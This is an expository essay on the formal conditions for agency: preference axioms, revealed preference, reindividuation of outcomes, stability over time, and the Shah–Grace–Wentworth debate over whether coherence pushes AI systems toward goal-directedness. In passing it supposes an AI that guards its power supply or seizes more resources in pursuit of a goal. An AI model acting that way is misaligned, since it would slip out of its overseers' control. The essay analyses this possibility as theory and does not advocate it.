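# Which formal conditions make a system an agent: preference stability, dominance and coherence over time

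## Preferences, gambles and agents: the basic notions

Decision theory studies the reasoning behind choices. Its basic unit is a preference for one thing over another, held by a person, an animal, a firm or a computer program. Economists, philosophers and computer scientists use such preferences to explain what a system has done and to predict what it will do. Often they also treat whatever has preferences as an agent.

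We can predict very little about what a system will do from knowing only that it prefers A to B. A shopper who prefers apples to pears may still buy pears because she believes the apples are sour, because her taste changed on the way to the shop, or because the only apples left are bruised and her preference never covered bruised apples. What must be true of a system before we can use its preferences to predict what it will do? If a system meets those conditions, is it an agent, or merely something that people can describe as one?

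### Outcomes, gambles and rankings

An outcome is a final result that a system may care about. Its description normally leaves out the choices that led to it, for example "a week in Lisbon" rather than "a week in Lisbon after turning down Barcelona".

Few choices guarantee a particular outcome, so the theory also needs gambles. A gamble, often called a lottery, is a set of possible outcomes with a probability for each. Demski, a researcher on AI alignment, defines gambles recursively: an outcome is a gamble, and so is any probability distribution over finitely many gambles. A gamble can therefore have other gambles as prizes. For example, suppose a coin flip pays A on heads and, on tails, a second coin flip between A and B. This gives a 3/4 chance of A and a 1/4 chance of B, and the theory treats the two descriptions as the same gamble.

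A preference relation specifies, for any two options A and B, whether A is at least as preferred as B (written A ≽ B). If A ≽ B holds and B ≽ A does not, the system strictly prefers A to B (A ≻ B). If both hold, it is indifferent between them (A ~ B). If neither holds, there is a preferential gap between A and B.

A policy is a rule that gives the system's action in every situation it could face. A thermostat has a policy, whether or not it has preferences. Deriving a policy from a ranking also requires beliefs about which action leads to which outcome. Even then, several policies may fit, because the ranking does not determine what to do when the system has no strict preference.

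### Indifference and preferential gaps

A single choice cannot distinguish a system that is indifferent between two options from one that has a preferential gap between them, because either system may pick either option. A small improvement to one option does distinguish them. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, gives the example of a holiday in Barcelona, which has Gaudí's architecture, or in Lisbon, which is cheaper. If a traveller prefers neither and the price of Lisbon then drops by ten euros, she prefers discounted Lisbon to Lisbon at the old price. If she was indifferent between the cities, she must now also prefer Lisbon to Barcelona. If she still prefers neither city, she had a preferential gap.

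The reasoning rests on transitivity, the condition that if X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z, then X ≽ Z. Write L for Lisbon, L+ for discounted Lisbon and B for Barcelona. If L ~ B, then L+ ≽ L and L ≽ B give L+ ≽ B. If B ≽ L+ also held, then L ≽ B and B ≽ L+ would give L ≽ L+, which contradicts her preference for the discount. So L+ ≻ B. A gap differs from indifference in that some improvements do not create a preference, though a large enough discount might.

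According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, the statistician Leonard Savage hinted at this argument in 1954, and R. Duncan Luce set it out in 1958, crediting Howard Raiffa. Critics object that a traveller who still hesitates after the discount may have a preference she has not yet worked out, or that it may be indeterminate which way her preference goes, much as it can be indeterminate whether a man is bald. Wang replies that some choices stay hard even with perfect information about the results. This counts against ignorance as the explanation, but vagueness remains possible, so the hesitation is evidence of a gap in her preferences but not proof.

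### From a ranking to numbers

A utility function assigns a number to each option so that u(A) ≥ u(B) exactly when A ≽ B. For a finite set of options, such a function exists if and only if the ranking ≽ is transitive and complete, meaning that it has no preferential gaps. The numbers represent only the order of the options, so their averages can't be used to compare gambles. Suppose one coin flip decides between outcomes with utilities 2 and 4, and another between outcomes with utilities 0 and 5. The averages are 3 and 2.5. Replacing the 5 with a 10 preserves the order of the four outcomes but changes the averages to 3 and 5, so the second gamble now has the higher average.

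Decision theorists use gambles to measure how far apart outcomes lie in a person's preferences. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), someone prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. She is offered either Bangkok for certain or a gamble between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and the odds are adjusted until she is indifferent. If that happens at a 3/4 chance of Cardiff, then Bangkok lies three quarters of the way from Amsterdam to Cardiff on her preference scale. Bangkok gets 3/4 if Amsterdam is set at 0 and Cardiff at 1, or 4 if they are set at 1 and 5. The zero and the unit are arbitrary, as on a thermometer, but the relative size of the intervals is not.

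The method takes for granted that she values a gamble at its expected utility, the sum of the utilities of its outcomes, each multiplied by its probability:

EU(G) = p₁u(O₁) + p₂u(O₂) + … + pₙu(Oₙ)

In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern replaced this assumption with conditions on the ranking itself.

### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

The gamble pA + (1 − p)C yields A with probability p and C otherwise. The four axioms apply to all gambles A, B and C.

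| Axiom | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Of any two gambles, one is at least as preferred as the other. | A ≽ B or B ≽ A |
| Transitivity | If A is at least as preferred as B, and B as C, then so is A as C. | If A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C |
| Continuity | If B ranks between A and C, the system is indifferent between B and some mixture of A and C. | If A ≽ B ≽ C, then pA + (1 − p)C ~ B for some p from 0 to 1 |
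| Independence | Mixing A and B with the same gamble in the same proportion never changes their order. | A ≽ B if and only if pA + (1 − p)C ≽ pB + (1 − p)C, whenever 0 < p ≤ 1 |

The hesitating traveller violates completeness. Transitivity excludes cycles, such as preferring tea to coffee, coffee to cocoa and cocoa to tea. Continuity excludes outcomes so bad that a modest gain is never worth even a tiny probability of them. Many people think death is such an outcome when offered a gamble between dying and winning ten dollars, yet they would cross a street to pick up a ten-dollar bill, which carries a small risk of being killed.

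Independence has the most famous counterexample, which the economist Maurice Allais published in 1953. Imagine a draw from a hundred numbered tickets. A safe option pays $2,400 on every ticket. A risky option pays nothing on ticket 1, $2,500 on tickets 2 to 34, and $2,400 on the remaining 66. Many people take the safe option. Now let those 66 tickets pay nothing under either option, and many of the same people switch to the risky one. No utility function fits both choices. The 66 tickets pay the same whichever option one takes, so they cancel out, and preferring the safe option requires

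0.34 × u($2,400) > 0.33 × u($2,500) + 0.01 × u($0),

while the later switch requires the opposite inequality. Decision theorists still disagree about whether the people or the axiom should give way.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a ranking of all the gambles over a finite set of outcomes satisfies the four axioms if and only if it orders them by expected utility for some utility function u on the outcomes, so that A ≽ B exactly when EU(A) ≥ EU(B). The function is unique except for its zero and unit, since any other that works has the form au + b, with a positive. This is a representation theorem, which shows that preferences meeting certain axioms can be described as maximizing expected utility.

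The theorem concerns a system's ranking at one time and does not imply that the system had the same ranking yesterday or will act on it tomorrow. It also does not show that a system violating the axioms is open to a money pump, a series of trades that the system finds acceptable but that leaves it worse off by its own preferences. That claim comes from other arguments with their own premises. Nor does the theorem restrict how the choices are produced. A program that looks up every answer in a stored table can satisfy the axioms without ever computing a utility. The function u summarizes the ranking, so, as far as the theorem goes, explaining a choice by saying that it maximizes u only restates the ranking.

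### Pattern or cause

A "preference" can mean a pattern in what a system chooses, or something inside the system that makes it choose that way. The philosopher Beck (2024), in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, traces the first meaning to a 1938 paper by the economist Paul Samuelson, who wanted to free economics from utility because it seemed impossible to measure. In this tradition, a revealed preference is one that an observer identifies from a system's choices without assuming anything about its inner workings.

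Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, defend the view that preferences are mental states which cause choices. They argue that physicists accept electrons, which nobody observes directly, because their best theories require them, and that economists' best theories likewise require preferences. They also separate two claims that the phrase "revealed preference" tends to blur: that choices are the only evidence about preferences, and that preferences are nothing but choices. One can accept the first without accepting the second. The word "revealed" suggests that choices are evidence of something else.

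Beck sets out two standard objections to equating preferences with patterns of choice. The first is that choices also depend on beliefs. If Sam eats a spoonful of wasabi, thinking it is avocado cream, an observer who concludes that Sam likes wasabi will predict the next meal badly. The second is that if preferring the vegetarian dish just is choosing it, the preference cannot causally explain the choice.

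Thoma (2020), in *In defence of revealed preference theory*, concedes that the theorist must draw on mental states to describe the options (Sam chose "what looked like avocado"), but maintains that the preference among options so described can remain a matter of behaviour. A case from the economist Amartya Sen, which Dietrich and List discuss, shows how much this concession weakens the behavioural view. A dinner guest offered a large, a medium and a small apple takes the medium one; when the large apple is gone, he takes the small one. No strict ranking of the apples yields both choices. A ranking that includes "taking the biggest apple left" as part of the outcome does, but so would several other explanations involving norms and esteem. The choices alone cannot show which explanation is right, so Dietrich and List would ask the guest. Guala (2019), in *Preferences*, rejects both the behavioural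 and the mentalistic reading and holds that preferences are belief-dependent dispositions that quite different mechanisms can produce.

The reading also affects the axioms. If preferences are choices, completeness is guaranteed only if the observer counts every pick as proof that the chosen option is at least as preferred as the other. The system has to pick something, so every pair of options is then ranked. Wang's conclusion that revealed preference theory allows no gaps depends on this assumption. Suppose the traveller picks Lisbon over Barcelona on Monday and Barcelona over discounted Lisbon on Tuesday, as a gap allows. The observer then infers L ≽ B and B ≽ L+, and by transitivity L ≽ L+, although the traveller plainly prefers the discount. The gap now looks like a breach of transitivity. An observer who watches how choices respond to small improvements can instead detect the gap in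 behaviour.

Research on AI systems has inherited these ambiguities. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) treats a model's preferences as its dispositions to choose and has models carry out the tasks they pick, whereas studies of stated preference only ask models what they would prefer. In *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (2026), the economists Bergemann, Koh and Morris distinguish a literal reading, on which an AI system's preferences are whatever its training reinforced, from a metaphorical one, on which "preference" is shorthand for coherent choice.

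### Constraint, rationality and agency

Arguments about preferences often run together three questions: when preferences constrain behaviour, when they are rational, and when their bearer is an agent.

Preferences constrain behaviour when they rule out some action. They can do this without being rational. Someone who always picks tea over coffee, coffee over cocoa and cocoa over tea violates transitivity, but is still predictable in every choice between two of these drinks. Conversely, a ranking that lasts only an instant can satisfy all four axioms and leave the next action entirely open.

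Philosophers disagree about what makes preferences rational. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on decision theory, many reject completeness as a requirement because they think rationality governs the judgments an agent has without requiring it to have a judgment about everything. Most decision theorists still require that the agent could fill the gaps in its preferences without violating the other requirements. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that maximizing expected utility is neither necessary nor sufficient for rational agency, because a system can avoid exploitation without it and expected utility theory doesn't specify which preferences are acceptable.

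Agency involves conditions that are not among the axioms. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, defines an intentional agent as an entity that can act in a goal-directed way on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires. He starts from Daniel Dennett's test, which counts anything as an agent if it is "usefully and voluminously predictable" in terms of beliefs and desires. This test barely distinguishes an agent from an as-if agent, a system whose behaviour people can describe as pursuing goals in light of beliefs, whatever produces it. List worries that this makes agency depend on the observer, and he asks for good explanatory reasons to view the system as an agent. Shea (2026), in *Representation and Agency*, treats agency as a matter of degree. On his account, systems become more agentive partly by having better mechanisms for keeping their representations consistent and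 their behaviour unified in purpose. Coherence therefore counts towards agency when something in the system works to maintain it, so the stored table would not qualify even if its entries were orderly.

Bergemann and colleagues also describe a normative reading of AI preferences, which shows how easy it is to confuse the questions. In this reading, preference maximization is a benchmark for coherent agency. They also expect strong AI systems that compete in markets to have coherent preferences and so to resist money pumps. This forecast about the effects of competition could come true even if rationality does not require completeness, and a system that fits the forecast might still be an agent only in the as-if sense.

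## How a ranking can fail to rule out any behaviour

The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms appear to rule out a lot of behaviour. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* illustrates this with pizza toppings. Suppose a diner strictly prefers one topping to the other in each pair of onion, pineapple and mushroom. Her three preferences can combine in eight ways, six of which rank the toppings from best to worst. The other two are cycles, in which she would pay to swap one topping for the next until she was back where she began. Transitivity excludes both cycles.

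The axioms rule out a diner paying for a series of swaps that returns her to her original topping only because the outcomes are toppings. They do not specify what an outcome is. If an outcome may be everything that happens in an evening, including each swap and payment, the diner may prefer the evening in which she makes those swaps, and the axioms then rule out no behaviour.

### A utility function for every policy

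Call a complete record of what a system observes and does a history. Take any policy π and define a utility function on histories:

U(h) = 1 if the system takes the action that π prescribes at every step of h, and U(h) = 0 otherwise.

A system that follows π ends up with a history worth 1, whatever its surroundings do. No history is worth more than 1, so π maximizes expected utility whatever probabilities the system assigns to events. The ranking behind U also satisfies all four axioms, since it sorts histories into two classes and ranks gambles by their chance of yielding a history from the better class. Because π could be any policy, no behaviour can rule out that a system is maximizing expected utility.

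The function must assign value to the whole history rather than to each step. Suppose the system instead earned 1 for each step at which it followed π, and deviating once would keep it running for ten extra steps. It would then gain by deviating, so π would not be optimal. A randomised policy is optimal under a function that gives every history the same value.

The argument applies only to the claim that a system maximizes some unspecified utility function, which rules out no behaviour. If we know that the system maximizes a particular function U, we can predict each of its actions.

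Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, used this construction in 2018 against the argument that a very intelligent system will have coherent preferences, so it will maximize expected utility, and so it will pursue goals and gather the resources it needs for them. His counterexample is a robot that twitches constantly, seemingly at random. A robot that wanted to twitch as much as possible would guard its power supply and might try to seize more, but Shah's robot does neither. If it breaks down, it stops twitching, and the utility function that fits it gives the value 1 to the history in which it breaks down at that moment. Nobody can exploit the robot, because nothing counts as a loss to it.

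Shah adds that such a robot could even be intelligent, if it contained accurate predictions of the world that did not influence its movements. He grants that nobody would build one, but the axioms do not imply this.

Some cases of this kind are less contrived. In an example from Grace's *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021), someone pays to fly to Paris and then pays again to fly home. She is back where she started with less money, but the airline has not tricked her, because she wanted to visit Paris and come back.

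### Maurice and the description of outcomes

Philosophers and psychologists knew about this problem long before anyone applied it to robots. In 1975 the psychologist Amos Tversky pointed out that some interpretation of the consequences will always satisfy the axioms unless there are limits on how a theorist can interpret them. Ordinary practice leaves room for this problem because, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, most contemporary authors let consequences include any facts about a person's situation that matter to her.

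The philosopher John Broome worked the problem out in *Weighing Goods* (1991) and in *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993), with the help of a traveller called Maurice. Maurice would rather stay at home than visit Rome, because cities bore him. He would rather visit Rome than go mountaineering, because mountains frighten him. But when the choice is between home and mountaineering he goes mountaineering, because he thinks it would be cowardly to stay at home. Writing H, R and M for the three options, his preferences form a cycle:

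H ≻ R ≻ M ≻ H.

Maurice can explain himself quite sensibly. Staying at home is cowardly only if he has turned down the mountains, so he really has two ways of staying at home. Let H_R be staying at home after turning down Rome, and H_M staying at home after turning down mountaineering. His preferences are then

H_R ≻ R ≻ M ≻ H_M,

which is an ordinary ranking. None of his choices has changed.

The problem is that this method can remove any cycle A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A, by splitting A into "A when the alternative is B" and "A when the alternative is C". Filipović (2024), in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, imagines an investor named Herb who wants only a good return. Herb prefers Fiat shares to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen, and Volkswagen to Fiat, because he hates the idea of buying Fiat when Volkswagen is on offer. Splitting Fiat in the same way removes Herb's cycle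 as easily as it removed Maurice's.

Broome's remedy is to count two outcomes as distinct only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. He calls such a difference a justifier. (Alternatively, one may keep the outcomes distinct and require people to be indifferent between them when there is no justifier.) If refusing the mountains really is cowardly, the cowardice makes staying at home worse, and Maurice may distinguish four outcomes. If it is not, there are only three outcomes, and his preferences among them form a cycle.

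Many decision theorists follow David Hume in holding that no preference is irrational on its own and that people are irrational only when their preferences conflict. These theorists cannot use Broome's remedy, because its limits require judging whether a single preference is rational. Broome concludes that they must accept any pattern of choice as rational.

It is also hard to say what counts as a justifier. Filipović changes Maurice's reason so that he would feel silly spending the day at home watching a documentary about mountains after refusing to climb one. To decide whether feeling silly is enough to make staying at home a different outcome, one must already know whether the feeling makes it rational to prefer one day at home to the other, which is what the justifier was supposed to determine.

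James Dreier proposed in 1996 to ask Maurice whether he prefers H_R to M, a choice he can never face. If mountaineering is on offer, staying at home means turning it down, so he can consider the question only in imagination. Transitivity still requires him to say yes, because he ranks H_R above R and R above M, so the requirement has some content again. Filipović objects that Herb could easily have all the imaginary preferences he needs. *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory* (Mamou 2018) objects instead that the test is too strict, using the example of a traveller called Mauricette, who makes the same choices as Maurice for different reasons. She likes skiing more than staying at home, and Rome more than skiing. But she stays at home when the alternative is Rome, because in Rome she would be homesick, knowing that she could have stayed. She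 seems as reasonable as Maurice, yet she fails Dreier's test because she prefers skiing to staying at home whatever else was on offer.

Mamou thinks that decision theory starts from a description that already includes everything the agent cares about, and that a separate theory has to choose this description. That would protect the axioms from careless redescription, but Herb does care about which shares stand next to Fiat, so the description of his options would have to include them. Filipović would give up fine descriptions altogether and accept that transitivity is required only in some domains.

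All these proposals restrict outcomes by something other than the axioms. They are also about rationality, which limits their use for prediction. Broome could deny that one twitch more or less gives anyone a reason to prefer one history to another, and so reject the utility function that fits Shah's robot, but the robot would still twitch. To predict behaviour, one needs to know which differences between outcomes a system responds to.

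### A theorem about final states

In 2024 the AI alignment researchers John Wentworth and David Lorell used a toy coherence theorem to show how much follows from one restriction of this kind, that only the state at the final moment has any value. In the theorem, a system moves between states in discrete steps, and each action leads to one definite next state. Suppose there are three states, A, B and C, and at every step the system can move to any other state or stay where it is. One possible policy is to always stay put.

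Suppose that this policy is optimal for some final values V(A), V(B) and V(C). With one step left, a system in A could finish in B or in C, but it finishes in A. That is optimal only if A is worth at least as much as the others. The same reasoning applies in B and in C, so there are three conditions:

- in A: V(A) ≥ V(B) and V(A) ≥ V(C)
- in B: V(B) ≥ V(A) and V(B) ≥ V(C)
- in C: V(C) ≥ V(A) and V(C) ≥ V(B)

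Together they give V(A) = V(B) = V(C). Conversely, if the three values are equal, every policy is optimal. So always staying put is optimal only for a system that is indifferent to the final state. The same proof shows that this is also true of the policy of going from A to B, from B to C and from C to A. But the policy of always going to A is optimal for a system that does have a preference, such as one for which A is worth 1 and the others 0.

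The result extends to any number of states. From each starting point, the final state that the policy reaches must be worth at least as much as every other reachable final state. If these inequalities connect all the final states in a closed loop, only equal values satisfy them. Otherwise, some unequal values also satisfy them. The result still holds approximately if the policy makes small mistakes. If the policy always comes within ε of the best achievable value, the three conditions hold to within ε, and no two of the final values differ by more than ε. The proof does not require a trader who tries to exploit the system with a money pump.

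Showing that no ranking fits a system's behaviour requires knowing its whole policy, including what it would do in states it never visits. An observer who watches the system stay in A throughout can explain this by supposing that A is the best state. The same kind of explanation fits any single history, because the observer can always rank its final state highest.

The result no longer holds if intermediate steps can carry rewards. Suppose ending in C is worth 5 and ending in either of the other two states is worth nothing, but the system earns 6 for every step at which it stays put. Leaving A for C then gains at most 5 and loses 6, so staying put is optimal even though the final states differ in value. A large enough reward for following any other policy would likewise make that policy optimal. Including a log of the system's actions in the final state would have the same effect, because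 a preference over final states would then be a preference over histories.

The theorem also leaves out much of what real systems have to deal with. Wentworth and Lorell think a little randomness in the transitions between states would be easy to add. But the proof fails if the system is uncertain which state it is in, because it then cannot attach a value to being in that state. Such a system may also benefit from storing information in its surroundings. The system in the theorem has no memory, so it must take the same action whenever it is in the same state at the same time, whatever its past. The theorem yields only values, whereas a full account of choice under uncertainty would have to derive probabilities as well.

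### Distant outcomes and preferential gaps

Wentworth and Lorell compare their result with the physics of electric fields. A suitable arrangement of charges can produce any field, but in the empty space away from the charges the field has to obey strict equations. They argue that coherence similarly restricts a system's behaviour at a distance from the things it cares about directly, as when it acts now for the sake of a later state.

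This conditional is correct, but it does not show that agents care only about distant states, and many plainly do not. Someone who goes for an hour's walk and returns home leaves the final state much as it was. Someone who refuses to tell a lie cares about what she is doing now. We will misjudge these people if we leave such concerns out of the description, but the theorem no longer applies once we include them. Shah is therefore right that we need a separate reason to think that a system cares about outcomes in the restricted sense.

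There may well be such reasons. Yudkowsky's answer to Shah is that training provides one, since a process that grades systems on later results will weed out those that keep ending up where they started. This is plausible for some ways of making AI systems, but it needs evidence about training, because the theorem simply assumes the restriction.

*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024) treats goal-directedness as a matter of degree. It compares the probability of drawing a policy at random with the probability of getting that policy by drawing a reward function at random and taking a near-optimal policy for it. The higher the second probability is relative to the first, the more goal-directed the policy is. Three states and a single move allow 27 policies, so a random draw yields "always go to A" with probability 1/27. If one instead picks a single valuable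 state at random and takes the best policy for reaching it, the probability is 1/3, nine times as high. This second method never produces "always stay put", so that policy's ratio is zero.

Xu and Rivera generated 10,000 random environments with ten states and four actions each, and trained classifiers to tell optimal policies from random ones. The most informative feature was whether a policy stayed put, and policies rated as more goal-directed stayed put less often. This agrees with the theorem, but the result depends on which rewards are drawn. If most of them rewarded staying put, the ratings would reverse.

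A system may also stay put because it has preferential gaps, a possibility the theorem excludes by assigning a number to every final state. Recall the traveller with a gap between Lisbon and Barcelona, and suppose she exchanges her ticket only for one she strictly prefers. She won't trade Lisbon for Barcelona, or Barcelona for discounted Lisbon, but she will trade Lisbon at the old price for discounted Lisbon. If each choice maximized the value of her final ticket, all three tickets would have to be equally valuable, and she would count under the theorem as a system to which the final state makes no difference. But she takes the discount every time and never gives it back, so the final state evidently does make a difference to her. She is better described by two scales, price and architecture, than by one. Lisbon does better on price and Barcelona on architecture, and she trades only when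 she can gain on one scale without losing on the other.

Inconsistent choices between final states therefore show a lack of preferences only if we assume completeness. Philosophers dispute whether a competent system must have complete preferences, and *There are no coherence theorems* argues that the theorems people usually cite do not establish this. The emptiness argument does not remove the traveller's gap. The function U fits her behaviour but does not represent her preferences about holidays.

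### Pressure towards coherence

Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, bases her reply to Shah on this difference between fitting a system's behaviour and representing its preferences. She accepts that any behaviour fits some utility function, but argues that making sense of a creature's behaviour from outside does not show that the creature is coherent inside. Suppose a twitching creature, whom Grace calls Alex, has preferences and beliefs that do not favour the exact series of twitches it makes. If Alex can notice the conflict and correct it, Alex will behave differently afterwards.

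She illustrates this with two parked cars, each with a couple inside. One couple is enjoying a chat. The other is stuck because one partner wants to climb a mountain, the other wants to swim in the sea, and neither will give way. Both cars are standing still, but the arguing couple will probably drive off once they settle their disagreement.

Grace also describes an assistant program that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to one with morning classes for $7, then accepts a $1 discount for going only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 for a membership no better than the $5 one. An observer could explain this by supposing that the program likes agreeing to things. But if it wants her to have both a good membership and more money, and weighs the two differently in each comparison, it has a reason to change. Its makers have a reason to change it too, and competitors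 that waste less may displace it.

Grace also claims that such corrections tend to make a system more goal-directed. A creature that treats a red ball as worth anything from ten to fifteen blue balls will probably settle on one value, such as twelve. It is unlikely to start valuing one exact sequence of trades instead. Once it has settled, it wastes less and so pushes more steadily in one direction, as a company does when it stops rotating among three chief executives with different plans. Twitching robots remain possible, but few correction processes would produce one. Shah's construction does not affect this argument, which is about how likely such outcomes are.

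Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who replied to Grace, doubts that anyone knows what the internal preferences are. Grace suggests in a footnote that something inside a creature may count as a preference if it tends to produce actions that favour certain outcomes across a range of circumstances. Ngo argues that this still defines preferences by behaviour, so Shah's criticism still applies. He compares utility to the health points of characters in computer games. One can prove theorems about health points, and they have some connection with real health, but a surgeon who tried to build an artificial liver with as many health points as possible would make little progress. Daniel Kokotajlo answered that a theory of health points would be a great advance if it helped doctors decide whom to treat first. Ngo agreed about that use, but not about using the idea to design livers or, by analogy, AI systems.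 His objection doesn't affect the example of the parked cars, since everyone knows what it is for two people to disagree, but it does apply to systems in which nobody has yet identified anything that plays the part of the two partners.

Shah's own objection was that Grace had assumed goals from the start. In their exchange, she distinguished weak goals from strong ones. A system has weak goals if some drive towards something at least sometimes affects its decisions, and strong goals if it pursues outcomes consistently and effectively. Shah agreed that coherence gives a system with weak goals a reason to develop strong ones. He had denied that intelligence alone gives a system even weak goals, but Grace had not argued that it does. After the exchange, Grace wrote a summary that Shah approved, AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* It accordingly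 grants that coherence is compatible with any history of behaviour.

Neither of them knows how strong the pressure is. Grace notes that people still make the Allais choices after hundreds of thousands of years of evolution, but adds that engineers may correct a computer far faster. Some odd preferences create no internal pressure to change. A creature that always values a red ball at fifteen blue balls on Tuesdays and at ten on other days has no conflict to resolve. Its owner may still want to change it, though. If she refuses to pay $13 for a red ball, and on Tuesday her assistant buys her one for $15, the two of them together could have done better.

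## Stability: what must stay fixed for choices to reveal one ranking

A creature might value a red ball at fifteen blue balls on Tuesdays and at ten on other days. We could say that its ranking changes every Tuesday and changes back on Wednesday, or that it has one permanent ranking of outcomes that include the day of the week. Both descriptions fit all its trades. But an observer who is free to assume a change of ranking between any two choices can explain any behaviour, as can one who is free to assign values to whole histories. To learn a system's ranking from several choices, we have to assume that something stays fixed from one choice to the next.

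### Three kinds of stability

A system with preference relation ≽ₜ at time t is stable over a period if ≽ₜ and ≽ₜ′ are the same relation for all times t and t′ in that period. A system may be stable over an afternoon but not over a decade.

Stability across contexts is similar. Let ≽(c) be the relation that the system's choices express in context c. The system is stable across contexts if ≽(c) and ≽(c′) are the same whenever c and c′ differ only in ways that do not change the outcomes, such as the wording of a question or the order of a menu. A patient lacks this stability if he accepts an operation when the surgeon says that 90 in 100 patients survive it, but refuses when she says that 10 in 100 die. Experimenters test language models similarly by rewording a question. The definition depends on how one describes outcomes. If "an operation that the surgeon described in terms of deaths" counted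 as a separate outcome, the patient's answers would fit a single ranking.

A system that can alter its own preferences is stable under self-change if it chooses to keep its present ranking whenever it can choose which ranking to have later.

None of these kinds of stability guarantees another. The patient may have given the same two answers for thirty years. A child may want to be a firefighter however the question is worded, but want something else at twenty. A smoker may prefer smoking to abstaining every day, under any wording, and still gladly take a pill to remove that preference. In *AGI-08 Talk*, the computer scientist Omohundro (2009) imagines a system that loves books until a mutation, or a suggestion from a malicious arsonist, gives it the goal of burning them. The system would never have chosen this change, so it was stable under self-change but not over time. It may also have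 valued the same book differently under different descriptions.

The philosopher Brian Kim draws on psychological research suggesting that people often construct their preferences only when they face a decision. If so, the patient may have had no ranking before the surgeon spoke. Kim thinks these findings seriously challenge the traditional view that instrumental rationality requires coherence among all of a person's beliefs and desires. He starts instead from a minimal notion that requires coherence only relative to a particular goal.

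### Six explanations of one reversal

On Monday a woman picks soup over salad for lunch, and on Tuesday she picks salad over soup. Her ranking may have changed overnight. She may have learned something about the soup, such as that the cook has started to oversalt it. Her ranking may be constant but take the date into account, with soup best on Mondays and salad best on Tuesdays. She may be indifferent between the dishes, or have a preferential gap between them, and have picked arbitrarily both times. Or she may have pointed to the wrong dish on one of the days.

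Further choices can separate these explanations. The table lists what each predicts, assuming that any strict preference she has is worth more to her than ten cents.

| Explanation | Offer to swap dishes at once | Same choice in later weeks | Ten cents off one dish | Soup guaranteed to be as she expected on Monday |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed ranking | Declines on both days | Salad | Salad, whichever is cheaper | Salad |
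| New information | Declines on both days | Salad | Salad, whichever is cheaper | Soup |
| Date is part of the outcome | Declines on both days | Soup on Mondays, salad on Tuesdays | The day's dish | The day's dish |
| Indifference | Either | Either | The cheaper dish | Either |
| Preferential gap | Either | Either | Either | Either |
| Random error | Accepts on the day of the slip | Mostly one dish, on any day | Mostly that dish | Mostly that dish |

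Any two explanations differ in at least one column, but some pairs are hard to separate. If she slipped on Monday and has preferred salad all along, she will go on picking salad, exactly as she would after a change of ranking. Only the offer to swap on Monday, or choices from before Monday, can reveal the difference. The date can also be confused with a taste for variety. To check, one could serve her salad on Monday and let her choose on Tuesday. If she cares about the date she will pick salad again, and if she wants variety she will pick soup. A choice in advance helps as well. With a constant ranking of dated lunches, she would order soup for Monday and salad for Tuesday on Sunday evening. (Some people predictably go back on such orders as the date approaches, which economists often explain by hyperbolic discounting, a pattern in which the value of a reward climbs steeply once it is near.)

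But all these tests assume stability. We can infer Monday's ranking from the later choices only if the ranking has not changed again. Tests of the axioms need the same assumption. Suppose she picks soup over salad on Monday, salad over a sandwich on Tuesday, and a sandwich over soup on Wednesday. If a single strict ranking produced all three choices, it violates transitivity. If her ranking may change every night, each choice fits some transitive ranking, and no series of choices could reveal a violation. An experimenter could have her choose from all three pairs on one form, then serve her choice from one pair drawn at random. This comes close to revealing her ranking at a single time, but it doesn't show what she will choose next week.

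It is enough to assume that changes are rare. Suppose that her ranking reverses overnight with probability 1/100, that she slips on any day with probability 1/10, and that she was equally likely to prefer either dish at the start. If she picks soup one day and salad the next, a slip is about 22 times as probable as a change. But if she picks soup for five days and then salad for five days, one change in the middle is about 300 times as probable as a constant preference with five slips. The observer can then infer a change from her choices, but only because the observer assumed beforehand that changes are rare.

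### Stable tastes in economics

Economists have often made a stronger assumption, that tastes do not change at all. Stigler and Becker (1977) defended it in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* with a new reading of the proverb in their title. On their reading, people don't argue about tastes because tastes, like the Rocky Mountains, are the same for everyone and will still be there next year.

Stigler and Becker defend the assumption of constant tastes on methodological grounds. They argue that an economist who explains a change in behaviour by a change in taste has nothing more to say about it, while one who assumes constant tastes has to keep looking for a change in prices or incomes. They admit that nobody can prove the assumption directly, because it is a claim about the world and not a proposition of logic, and they propose to judge it by the explanations it produces.

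Music is a hard case for the claim that tastes stay fixed, because people who listen to good music often come to want more of it. "De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum" models a listener who wants "music appreciation", which she produces from her time and her skill, and listening adds to her skill. Suppose an hour of listening gives her one unit of appreciation at first and two units later. Each unit then takes her half an hour instead of an hour, so she consumes more of it. Her utility function U(M, Z), where M is appreciation and Z is everything else, does not change.

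Past heroin use makes euphoria harder to produce, which raises its price. Suppose a dose yields ten units of euphoria at first and only five later. A user who then settles for eight units needs 1.6 doses instead of one, so he takes more heroin and gets less euphoria. This happens only if his demand for euphoria is inelastic, meaning that he cuts back little when its price goes up. Stigler and Becker infer that a tax will have a relatively small effect on addicts' use of a good if the addiction is harmful, and a relatively large effect if it is beneficial.

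That inference could turn out to be false, so the assumption has some content. But the constant ranking is of appreciation and euphoria, which nobody sells and no observer can see. Someone who records only purchases will still see people's choices between concert tickets and other goods change over time. And if nobody can measure a listener's skill independently, an economist can always assume whatever level of skill would explain her behaviour. Saying that her taste changed then differs little from saying that her skill did.

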